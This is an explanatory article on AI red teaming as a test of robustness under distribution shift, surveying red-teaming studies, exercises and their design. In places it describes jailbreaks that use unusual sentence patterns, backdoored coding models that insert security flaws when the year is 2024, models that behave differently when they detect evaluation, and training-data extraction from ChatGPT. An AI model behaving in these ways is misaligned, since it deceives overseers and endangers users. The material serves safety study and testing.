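# Human and AI red teaming as tests of robustness under distribution shift

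## Red teaming, distribution shift and what models assume

Red teaming is a structured search for inputs, conditions or uses in which a system fails. In artificial intelligence, the system under test (the target) might be a chatbot, an image classifier or the controller of a robot arm. People devise the tests in human red teaming, with or without simple tools, while an AI system or a search algorithm devises them in automated red teaming. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually in a controlled environment and with the developers' help.

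People also use the term much more loosely. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), objects to calling all AI testing red teaming, when red teaming is one phase of a longer process. Practitioners still lack agreed definitions, but the core idea is fairly stable. A red team looks for the conditions in which a design breaks, whereas an ordinary test samples the conditions that the designers expect.

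### From war games to chatbots

Subhabrata Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game for Prussian officers in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The army adopted the game in 1824 (Henning, 2021, *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*). Majumdar and colleagues give the date as 1812, but that is when the game's inventor, the elder Reisswitz, presented a version to the king.

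During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began having independent evaluators attack its own classified computer systems as an intruder would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA created a unit called Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues write that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

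They tell this history to criticize what red teaming has become. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking, in which people with different training ask, before anyone has built a system, what they did or neglected to do that could make it fail in real use. AI companies mostly attack finished models instead. That complaint seems fair, but attacking a finished model can also be a way to examine assumptions, ones that nobody wrote down because the model learned them in training.

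### Two distributions and a bird

A learned assumption is a regularity of the training data that a model relies on and that may not hold elsewhere. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, and nearly every landbird has land, the classifier can score well by relying almost entirely on the background. It may then label a duck in a field as a landbird.

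To state this exactly, write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the right answer, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for a loss, which here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nominal conditions, the ordinary ones that the training data represent, are a probability distribution $P_0(X,Y)$. Changed conditions are another distribution, $P_1(X,Y)$. There is a distribution shift when $P_0 \neq P_1$. The model's expected loss under each is

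$$R_0(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_1(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and expected accuracy is one minus the loss. Training pushes down an estimate of $R_0$, namely the average loss over the training examples. $P_1$ appears nowhere in that procedure.

Liu and colleagues then divide the input's features into two kinds. Content features $C(X)$, such as the shape of the bill, have the same relation to the answer under both distributions ($P_0(Y\mid C)=P_1(Y\mid C)$). Environmental features $Z(X)$, such as the background, have a relation to the answer that changes between them ($P_0(Y\mid Z)\neq P_1(Y\mid Z)$). Using a model that relies on $Z$ amounts to assuming that $P(Y\mid Z)$ will stay as it was in training. This reliance is reasonable if $R_0$ is the only criterion, because the background is evidence about the bird under $P_0$, and a model that ignored it might score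 slightly worse.

Besides correlations that break, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) considers conditions that were rare in training and become common, and conditions that were absent from training. A change of lighting could be any of these. Dusk may be rare in the training photographs, infrared lamps may be absent, and if the photographer visited the lake only in the mornings, morning light will have become a sign of waterbirds.

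### Average, named change, worst case

Three questions about a model are easily confused: how well it does on average in nominal conditions, how well it does when one named thing changes, and how badly an adversary can make it do. In an invented example, a bird classifier labels 1,000 photographs. It is right 98% of the time when the background matches the bird and 40% of the time when it does not.

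| Question | Backgrounds | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in nominal conditions | 950 match, 50 do not | 931 + 20 = 951 |
| Performance under a named change | drawn at random: 500 match, 500 do not | 490 + 200 = 690 |
| Worst case | an adversary tries 50 for each bird and keeps any that causes an error | 80 |

The 80 is an assumption of the example, but the figure has to be at or below 400 as long as the 50 include typical mismatched backgrounds. The 40% is an average over such backgrounds, and the adversary takes the worst one for each bird. In symbols, with $X_b$ for the bird pasted onto background $b$ and $B$ for the set of backgrounds allowed, the worst-case loss is

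$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{b\in B}\ \ell(f(X_b),Y)\Big].$$

The set $B$ comes from the threat model, a statement of who or what may cause a failure, with what access and resources, and what counts as failure. One can also take the worst case over whole distributions, $\sup_{q\in Q}R_q(f)$, where $Q$ is the set of distributions one is prepared to face. Liu and colleagues describe training methods that minimise an estimate of this quantity instead of the plain average.

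Testing on a hundred times more nominal photographs would make the 95.1% figure more precise, but not the figures in the other two rows, unless somebody scored the mismatched photographs separately. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, made this point about testing in general, noting that a system with 99% accuracy can have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%. They also thought that testing on a shifted dataset was insufficient because the result is still an average that weights every error equally, so misidentifying a can in the road counts the same as misidentifying a pedestrian. They proposed borrowing a practice from software engineering, in which testers write cases for particular corner conditions and rank them by how much harm a failure would do.

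Real classifiers show the same pattern as the invented one. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got 96.3% right on the untouched images and 75.6% when each object sat on a background from a randomly chosen class. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that could lower accuracy on their own, so the team also pasted objects onto different backgrounds from the *same* class, and accuracy was 89.9%. About 6 of the lost percentage points are therefore associated with the editing and about 14 with the misleading background.

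To measure the worst case, the researchers searched for backgrounds that would fool the classifier. The most effective single insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The figure rose to 67% when the adversary could choose any insect background for each object. When backgrounds of every class were available, 87.5% of objects had at least one that fooled the classifier. Each number is an attack success rate, here the share of objects on which the attack works. The rates differ because the adversary may try more backgrounds in some cases than in others, which is one reason such rates need careful definition.

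In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that the more accurate models of the time depended less on backgrounds, but the problem has faded unevenly since then. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to text. In one test, the models had to classify a car as an urban or a country type in composite pictures where the background and a nearby object (a traffic light, a cow) could each suggest the wrong answer. The researchers scored each model on its worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on the general benchmark ImageNet, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this test, where random guessing would score about 50%.

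Where only model size varied, the larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst combination. Individual comparisons split almost evenly, so the safer conclusion is that larger models were not reliably better, rather than that they were worse. Careful selection of training data looked more useful than increasing model size. The test is also a mild worst case, because it covers only eight named combinations and nobody searched for harder ones.

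Systems that describe pictures in words can make a related error. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they can report objects that are missing from a picture because such objects usually appear against that background. Engineers can do a good deal to correct an assumption once they know about it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on the worst group of a waterbird benchmark, even with no mismatched examples in the training data, though someone first had to notice that the backgrounds mattered.

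### A malicious prompt and a change of light

Language models can learn to treat a sentence's grammatical pattern as a sign of its subject, which makes them less accurate when that pairing changes. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2 models extra training on facts in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. When they asked about the same facts using another area's pattern, accuracy fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.40–0.51. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their antonyms, accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above.

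The paper's most memorable example is the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which still gets the answer "France". The antonym result is better evidence, because the models mostly failed on such scrambled prompts in the experiment just described, so the Paris example is not very representative.

A user who phrases things unusually can violate this assumption by accident. Shaib and colleagues also showed that a person can exploit it deliberately by choosing sentence patterns that lead models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Similarly, a classifier trained in daylight may fail at dusk or when someone deliberately lights the scene with a colour that causes errors. The malicious prompt and the change of light both produce inputs for which a regularity from training no longer holds.

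Natural and adversarial shifts differ in how the inputs arise. Dusk does not depend on $f$, whereas an adversary picks the input after studying $f$, or at least after trying it a few times. A rare failure can therefore become frequent under attack. A camera will rarely encounter a failure that needs a one-in-a-million coincidence of glare and fog, but an adversary who finds a one-in-a-million prompt can send it every day. Fixing the classifier for dusk does not change dusk, but an adversary will respond to a fix by looking for another failure.

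Natural shifts are not necessarily easier to handle than adversarial ones. A threat model may let an adversary alter only a few words or a small patch of an image, whereas fog alters every pixel at once. A guarantee over the set $Q$ covers a natural shift $P_1$ only if $P_1$ is in $Q$. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues built their method for predicting robot failures around changes in the robot's surroundings.

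In the April 2025 Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues similarly distinguish misuse, where the user is an adversary, from mistakes, where the difficulty is the complexity of the world. They expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse, and they leave mistakes out of their scope. That expectation is plausible if the testing is of the kind that mature engineering disciplines do, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues complained that machine learning mostly used weaker tests.

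### Stress-testing an assumption

Shah and colleagues also describe a procedure for checking whether an assumption holds. They wrote it for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, but it would also work for the bird classifier.

1. Take the argument that some safety measure works.
2. Pick out a property on which the argument depends.
3. Check whether the property holds, and include worst cases that an adversary has chosen.
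4. Treat any counterexample as a vulnerability in the measure.

Their example is the assumption that reinforcement learning from human feedback will make models honest. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. The assumption doesn't specify where the models will be used, so it covers every possible use, and the red team may choose any of them.

This is also why such tests are better at showing weakness than safety. One dishonest answer in one setting refutes the claim that a model is honest in all settings. If the team finds none, there may be none, or there may be a method of attack that nobody on the team thought of. In the earlier notation, any condition $\hat q$ that a red team finds satisfies $R_{\hat q}(f)\le\sup_{q\in Q}R_q(f)$, so more searching can raise the lower bound on the worst-case loss but can't give an upper bound.

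Testing more prompts does not help much by itself. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, 1,000 prompts drawn at random will all pass about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.905$. A skilled attacker chooses prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Shah and colleagues recall a group of defences for image classifiers presented at a conference in early 2018. Within months, Athalye and colleagues designed better attacks that fully defeated six of the seven defences they examined and partly defeated the other.

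DeepMind's answer is to give the attackers advantages. The red team may get full knowledge of the safeguards or face safeguards with loosened thresholds. Its members should be separate from the people who built the defence, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. If a well-resourced team with these advantages still finds nothing, Shah and colleagues count that as only some evidence of robustness.

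Some failures can go undetected through a great deal of testing. In another of their cases, Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models kept this behaviour after standard training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anyone who tested them with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and the change of year to 2024 would have been the distribution shift that triggered the flaws.

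The trigger can be something other than a date. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and may behave differently in each. For such a model, moving from testing to deployment is itself a distribution shift.

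## How the design of an exercise shapes what it finds

Testers who dated every prompt 2023 would have missed the flaws in Hubinger and colleagues' coding models. Other design choices can also cause testers to miss flaws, including who does the testing, for how long, with what access and under what instructions. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares red teaming to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they look suspicious to employees and so hinder testers trying to talk their way past the staff. A bank that picks the wrong tools for its priorities may be falsely reassured.

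### Six exercises and three kinds of team

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined what companies and researchers were calling red teaming. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it in the same words as NIST's glossary. That definition doesn't specify who should take part, which flaws matter or what should happen to the findings.

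One study collected six red-teaming exercises from public reports and news stories: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. Six is a small sample, and most of the information came from companies that chose what to disclose. The Bing Chat and GPT-4 exercises had several rounds, with early results setting the priorities for later ones, while the other four had a single round. Anthropic's exercise on Claude 2 specifically investigated national security risks, while most of the others had a broad brief to find harmful behaviour.

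The teams were chosen experts, crowds or language models, and their resources differed a good deal.

| Team | Exercises | Time and access | Risks it tended to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Bing Chat, GPT-4, Claude 2 | Open-ended, with six to seven months of testing in two cases; sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | Those the organisers had recruited experts for |
| Crowds | Claude 1, DEF CON | About 30 to 50 minutes per task; one task each at the live event; ordinary access only | Those where harmful output came quickly |
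| Language models | Gopher | Many prompts and much computing; usually full access to the target's parameters | Those that an automatic classifier could recognise |

Red teaming by crowds shows most clearly how the design of an exercise affects what testers find. Organisers gave vague instructions, hoping that different people would try different things. But testers had little time, and some kept probing the same area because harmful answers came easily there. Risks that take longer to expose may have gone untested.

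Experts have more time, but an organiser who recruits national security specialists has already guessed where the model is weak. When language models do the testing, one model writes prompts and a classifier flags offensive replies. The classifier was trained on an existing collection of offensive conversations, which covers only certain kinds of offensive reply. This kind of test therefore also relies on an assumption about what failures look like, and more prompts won't reveal a failure that the classifier can't detect.

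None of the six exercises gave a crowd open instructions together with ample time and resources. Feffer and colleagues thought this combination might widen the search, because testers would no longer gain by going for the failures that are quickest to find, although experts would still have to assess the results.

Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, including behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision to withhold the model. That may have been reasonable in each case, but the choice of team also matters to this decision. Employees may never recommend blocking their own company's release, and outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to stop it.

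### 104 papers and the comments to NIST

The same researchers then surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks. In 20 of them, people wrote and checked the tests by hand. In 42, AI helped generate test cases or find errors. Another 14 used a search procedure that kept modifying a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 attacked a particular component or weakness, such as poor support for a language.

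They also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour in question was harmful. They called a risk "dissentive" if people could disagree about it, as with hate speech, which has many definitions, or a violent image, which some people would accept in the right context. Behaviour that is unacceptable in any context, such as a model leaking private information, was a "consentive" risk. Of the papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks alone, 19 with consentive risks alone and 14 with both, while 2 began with neither.

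Feffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had put too much effort into behaviour that is sometimes acceptable. But it is hard to judge effort from a count of papers, and a test of such behaviour can still be informative. They note that researchers ask models how to build a bomb partly because developers have said that the models should refuse. An answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if the information is already in an encyclopedia.

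Published exercises differ in their threat models. Some papers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can corrupt the training data or run a search that needs a lot of computing power. A model might withstand the first attacker but not the second, yet all these papers describe their work as red teaming or something close to it.

Developers' responses were also hard to trace. Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and notified OpenAI. They published the paper 90 days later, and OpenAI changed the system and its terms of use only after that. Feffer and colleagues count this as a rare success, since most of the reported weaknesses persisted.

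To check these conclusions, they read the comments NIST received when it asked the public how to carry out the executive order. Google complained that people often used "red-teaming" as a catch-all, and several companies and civil society groups asked for a standard definition. Some of the companies asking for guidance had experience of red teaming, which is better evidence of confusion than complaints from critics would be. OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. OpenAI said it retests ChatGPT when the interface changes, even if the model stays the same.

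Companies and civil society groups disagreed about the role of outsiders in red teaming. Google wanted external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and thought developers need not publish many of the weaknesses found. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted teams to include people who resemble the system's expected users. Mozilla asked for independent testing. These positions fit their holders' interests, so the comments are better evidence of what the groups disagree about than of which arrangement finds more failures.

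### The charge of security theater

Some argue that red teaming comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

1. Officials and companies offer red teaming as an answer to a very wide range of worries about AI.
2. Each exercise examines only some failures, and its team, time and threat model help to determine which.
3. Companies have no common standard for reporting these choices, the failures found or the repairs made.
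4. Outsiders who hear that a company has red-teamed a model therefore learn little about what is safe.

Published reports support the third step well. Only three of the six exercises released specific examples of harmful behaviour. One of these released all 38,961 of its attacks, but none gave a complete account of its costs. Some secrecy is sensible because published attacks can help attackers, but the cost of an exercise or a list of untested areas would help them much less.

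Feffer and colleagues concede that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors. Their conclusion concerns what companies disclose and how people use the term in public debate. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further and treats public display as part of the purpose of red teaming, because announcing an exercise shows that a company is already acting on its critics' concerns. Some announcements may have that effect, but this doesn't tell us whether the testing behind them was any good.

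There is less evidence about red teaming inside companies. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations, notes that researchers have not fully examined how domain experts, automated tools, red teamers and users work together in the workplace.

### The question bank in use

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Suppose a hospital plans to use an assistant that reads patients' messages overnight and marks the ones that need a nurse at once. Suppose also that most of the urgent messages in the training data came from patients describing their own symptoms. The hospital might answer the main questions like this.

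| Question | The hospital's answer | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test? | The whole assistant, including its translation tool, just before launch | The team can find errors that begin in translation |
| What is the threat model? | Patients and relatives who write in unexpected ways; no attackers | Prompt injection stays untested, and the report must mention this |
| Which failure matters, and how much risk is acceptable? | An urgent message marked routine; no missed strokes or heart attacks in the test | The team can't redefine success afterwards |
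| Who takes part? | Nurses, interpreters, former patients and one outside engineer | Nobody knows children's medicine, which leaves a gap |
| What resources do they have? | Two weeks, with pay by the hour | Nobody earns more by repeating an easy failure |
| What are the instructions, methods and tools? | Find urgent messages that look routine; a language model may reword them | Rewording varies the language more than the medical situation |
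| Who receives the report? | The safety board gets everything; the public gets results and untested areas | Outsiders can see what the result covers |
| Who makes and checks repairs? | A named manager; a second team writes fresh messages | A repair has to work on more than the messages already found |

A former patient might write as a worried daughter: "Mum hasn't been herself since the new tablets." If the assistant marks this as routine, the team has found that it learned to assume urgent messages describe the writer's own symptoms. A crowd given 40 minutes and a bonus for each failure might instead have spent the time trying misspellings of "chest pain".

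The question bank helps because it forces someone to write down choices that would otherwise stay implicit. But a hospital could answer every question and still choose a poor team, and Feffer and colleagues left grading such plans to later work. Their questions also tend to assume an attacker (one is whether the team's resources match "those of the adversary"), although they do mention accidental spelling errors. For a natural shift, the organisers would need to ask whether the test conditions match those in which people will use the system.

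### Assumptions made before the model existed

The hospital fills in this form after it has already decided that software should sort the messages. Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues think that is too late to start, and want a red team to question that decision too.

They divide the work into two levels. Model-level red teaming looks for the limits of a model's abilities, for unusual cases that bring out unexpected behaviour, and for risks that belong to the model itself. System-level red teaming covers everything around the model, from the first proposal to the day the organisation switches the system off. It has seven stages, which would give the hospital questions like these:

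1. **Inception.** Does the hospital need AI, or would another night nurse solve the problem? What must the system never do?
2. **Design.** Will nurses stop reading messages that the assistant marks as routine? How will it show uncertainty?
3. **Data.** Which patients are rare in the old messages? Could the mix of patients change, or could someone tamper with the data?
4. **Development.** Can the hospital trust the outside software it builds on, and what could go wrong where the assistant connects to medical records?
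5. **Deployment.** Do real patients write as the developers expected? What happens on a very busy night or after a failed update?
6. **Maintenance.** Would anyone notice a slow fall in accuracy as conditions move away from those in training? When is retraining riskier than waiting?
7. **Retirement.** What happens to the stored messages, and will staff expect the replacement to have the same strengths as the old system?

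The framework explicitly covers distribution shift in the data stage, and again in maintenance as "model drift". It therefore covers changes that a single exercise before launch could easily miss. For example, a new clinic might bring in patients who seldom use the portal themselves, so relatives write most of the messages. In the imagined test, finding the failure depended on a former patient thinking of a relative's message. A red team at the data stage could have looked for messages from relatives in the records and noticed how few there were.

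Findings should also move between the levels. If the model misses relatives' messages, the people responsible for the system should reconsider whether nurses may rely on its "routine" label. If the hospital opens a clinic, the people testing the model should add messages from its patients. Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues add recommendations for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They want threat models to include interactions between agents, which can cause failures even when each agent passes its own test. They also propose centres that would route reports of flaws to everyone affected, since many products may use the same model.

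The framework has not been trialled, so it is unclear how many more failures a seven-stage exercise would find or what it would cost. Its designers admit that it would require organisational changes and tools that do not yet exist, and that cybersecurity practice may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, where they describe AI red teaming as a specialised development of cybersecurity red teaming.

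### Bad tests or bad reports?

If a company published every prompt, answer, cost and repair from an exercise, it would meet most of the complaints about reporting, and outsiders could see which risks the team had neglected. But full reporting doesn't make a narrow test broader. If a crowd spent its 40 minutes on easy attacks, the company would need to give testers more time or different incentives.

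Some limits would remain even with better reports and better teams. If many hospitals rely on the same assistant, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, and testers who examine only one hospital's copy might not see that danger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects several arguments that red teaming has inherent limits, including the claim that it can't adequately assess harms that arise once people use AI in social settings. It also cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. On that view, red teaming is a way to discover problems and shouldn't be expected to certify that a system is safe.

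Feffer and colleagues' charge of security theater is mainly about how red teaming is reported and used in public policy, while the evidence they present on teams and time is about the tests themselves. Subhabrata Majumdar's complaint is instead about when people start asking questions and how much of the system they examine. This is partly a dispute over terminology, since an organisation could call the early questioning a design review and the later attacks red teaming, and lose nothing as long as it did both.

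By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how the team starts from the harm that a product could do and works back to ways of causing it. They warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the product built around it, and that tests of the model can miss weaknesses elsewhere in the product.

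In one operation, the team found that an AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and use the service to reach internal resources. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. This supports the argument for looking beyond the model. It also shows that testing a finished product can expose a bad assumption, which someone might have caught earlier by asking at the design stage why a video tool needed network access.

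Bullwinkel and colleagues also test for failures that ordinary users run into by accident. They talked to a chatbot while playing people in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one. They think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone works to obtain it, and say that most safety research overlooks such accidental cases. This gives some support to the concession that companies may do useful red teaming in private. But the paper is a company's account of its own work, with five selected cases and no estimate of what the team missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard standard reporting as an open question.

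### Changing only the instructions

The six exercises in the 2024 paper differed in their targets, aims, teams and resources all at once, so comparing them can't show how much any single choice mattered. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated one choice, the instructions a red teamer receives, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The title refers to the framing effect, a finding in psychology that people decide differently when the same problem is worded differently.

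A review of 228 works, 38 on human red teaming and 190 on automated methods, found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four describe the main content of the instructions: how narrowly they name a risk, their length, their examples and their definitions of harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the target and means of access, rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of evaluation, the format of the results, limits on time or queries, whether testers work simultaneously, and incentives. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and time limits for human testers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

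The experiment then worked as follows.

1. The researchers took five instructions that organisations had written for human testers. They came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each one for three areas of risk (autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions.
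3. The same model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and an automated procedure refined them.
4. The researchers ran the attacks against five models with downloadable weights, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself, for 22,500 attacks in all.
5. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each response from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

Faulty responses reduced the total to 20,812. The attack success rates below are shares of these attempts, as judged by that one model.

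| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad risk / narrower risk / narrower risk with a specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference in these raw rates, about seven percentage points. After the researchers controlled for the other factors, length had the strongest statistical association, and short instructions did better than long ones. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use what it already knows, while long ones give it material for a convincing pretext and medium ones may restrict it without helping enough. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

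The small differences in the first row hide larger ones between areas of risk.

| Area of risk | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions were associated with less successful attacks for autonomy and physical harm. Feffer and colleagues cite GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, where the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.1% when the instructions specified loss of life instead of injury or damage in general. They think naming a severe harm triggers refusals.

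However, the levels differ in topic as well as detail. For autonomy, the broad instruction concerned people's ability to make their own decisions, the narrower one concerned copyright and other intellectual property, and the specific one called for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker for copyright than for a user's independence. The results are therefore good evidence that the content of an instruction matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of precision alone.

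### How large the effect is, and for whom

To compare the influence of instructions with that of the target, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the probability $p$ that an attack succeeds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}x+u_{\text{risk}}+u_{\text{template}}+u_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the instruction's level of detail, length, examples and definitions. Each $u$ is an adjustment for a particular area of risk, original instruction or target. The adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.214 for areas of risk and 0.273 for targets. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.214}\approx1.24$ for the area of risk and $e^{0.273}\approx1.31$ for the target. This would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% or 21% respectively.

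Feffer and colleagues infer that the choice of risk matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This holds at most for the five models in their main experiment. When they added a frontier model, the variance between models rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which would correspond to an odds ratio of about 5.7. The original estimates for risk and model are also not very precise, because they come from only three areas of risk and five models.

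The evidence for the effects of length, examples and definitions is observational. The researchers assigned the risk and its level of detail, but these other properties came with the original texts. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute instructions contained examples, and only those from Meta and the AI Security Institute defined harms. The apparent benefit of examples therefore rests on comparing two texts with three others. One of those three, Gray Swan's, covers when security professionals may restart a machine, and it may have been a poor guide to attacking a chatbot for reasons unrelated to examples.

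When the researchers repeated the exercise with a stronger attacking model, success rates rose overall and were again higher for broad risks than for narrower ones. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically clear unless the researchers removed the adjustment for differences between the original texts. Those clearer results depend on the assumption that the texts did not differ in other important ways. When the frontier model was the only target, length had no clear effect either.

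Success rates are also weak evidence of coverage. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise examines is largely a design decision. That seems right, but they measured how often attacks worked, not how many different weaknesses the attacks exposed. An example gives the attacker something to copy, which could raise the success rate but also narrow the search. Even with precise instructions, the attacking model did not always write precise tests. When instructed to seek a long copyrighted passage from *Snow Crash*, it requested a short poem about a hacker.

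The experiment included no human red teamers, so it did not measure any effect on people. Language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, and a definition of harm may make an attacking model more cautious in a way it would not make a paid tester. Earlier research on framing and on paid online work suggests that people would probably be affected too, but the size and even the direction of the effect could be different than in models.

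The review of 228 works found that people and AI systems usually receive different instructions. Organisers often set limits for people, such as Gray Swan's ban on destructive actions, whereas many automated attackers are prompted to ignore legal and ethical limits. People's attempts are usually judged afterwards, while an automated attacker often gets a score after each attempt and can use it to improve the next. If a study gives people and AI systems their usual instructions, any comparison of their success rates will partly reflect the difference in instructions.

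## How people red-team AI systems

A human red-teaming exercise has six steps. Organisers recruit testers, give them access to a target and brief them with written instructions. The testers probe the target and report what they find, and then somebody adjudicates, deciding which reports count. An exercise can lose or distort findings at any of these steps.

The three red-teaming efforts described here had very different designs. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to attack its language models. The models are long obsolete, but *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the people and their work in unusual detail.

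DEF CON held public red-teaming events in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, visitors attempted 21 set challenges, which the organisers list with their initial data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names eight organisations whose models the visitors tested, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2024, hackers looked for flaws in a single open model, OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes that event from the judges' perspective.

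OpenAI has recruited outside experts since it tested the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain the programme in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024). OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives figures for one model, GPT-4o.

| Exercise | Testers | Time | Pay or prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 US crowdworkers | Sets of five short conversations, at least two sets an hour | $7.50 to $9.50 a set for most; $20 an hour for 17 people | 38,961 attacks, about 35% successful by the workers' own ratings |
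| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 visitors | Under an hour each, over two and a half days | A $4,500 graphics processor for each of three winners | 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702 |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 visitors | Two days | $7,400 in bounties | 200 reports and several changes to OLMo's documentation |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | More than 100 outside testers | Several months of access | OpenAI pays members of its expert network | Qualitative findings, including unintended voice imitation |

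### Recruiting and access

Testers can only try attacks they think of, so the results depend partly on who is recruited. Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the models' programming ability. They think experts might have made some.

The headcount also overstates how varied the search was. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only two were over 64.

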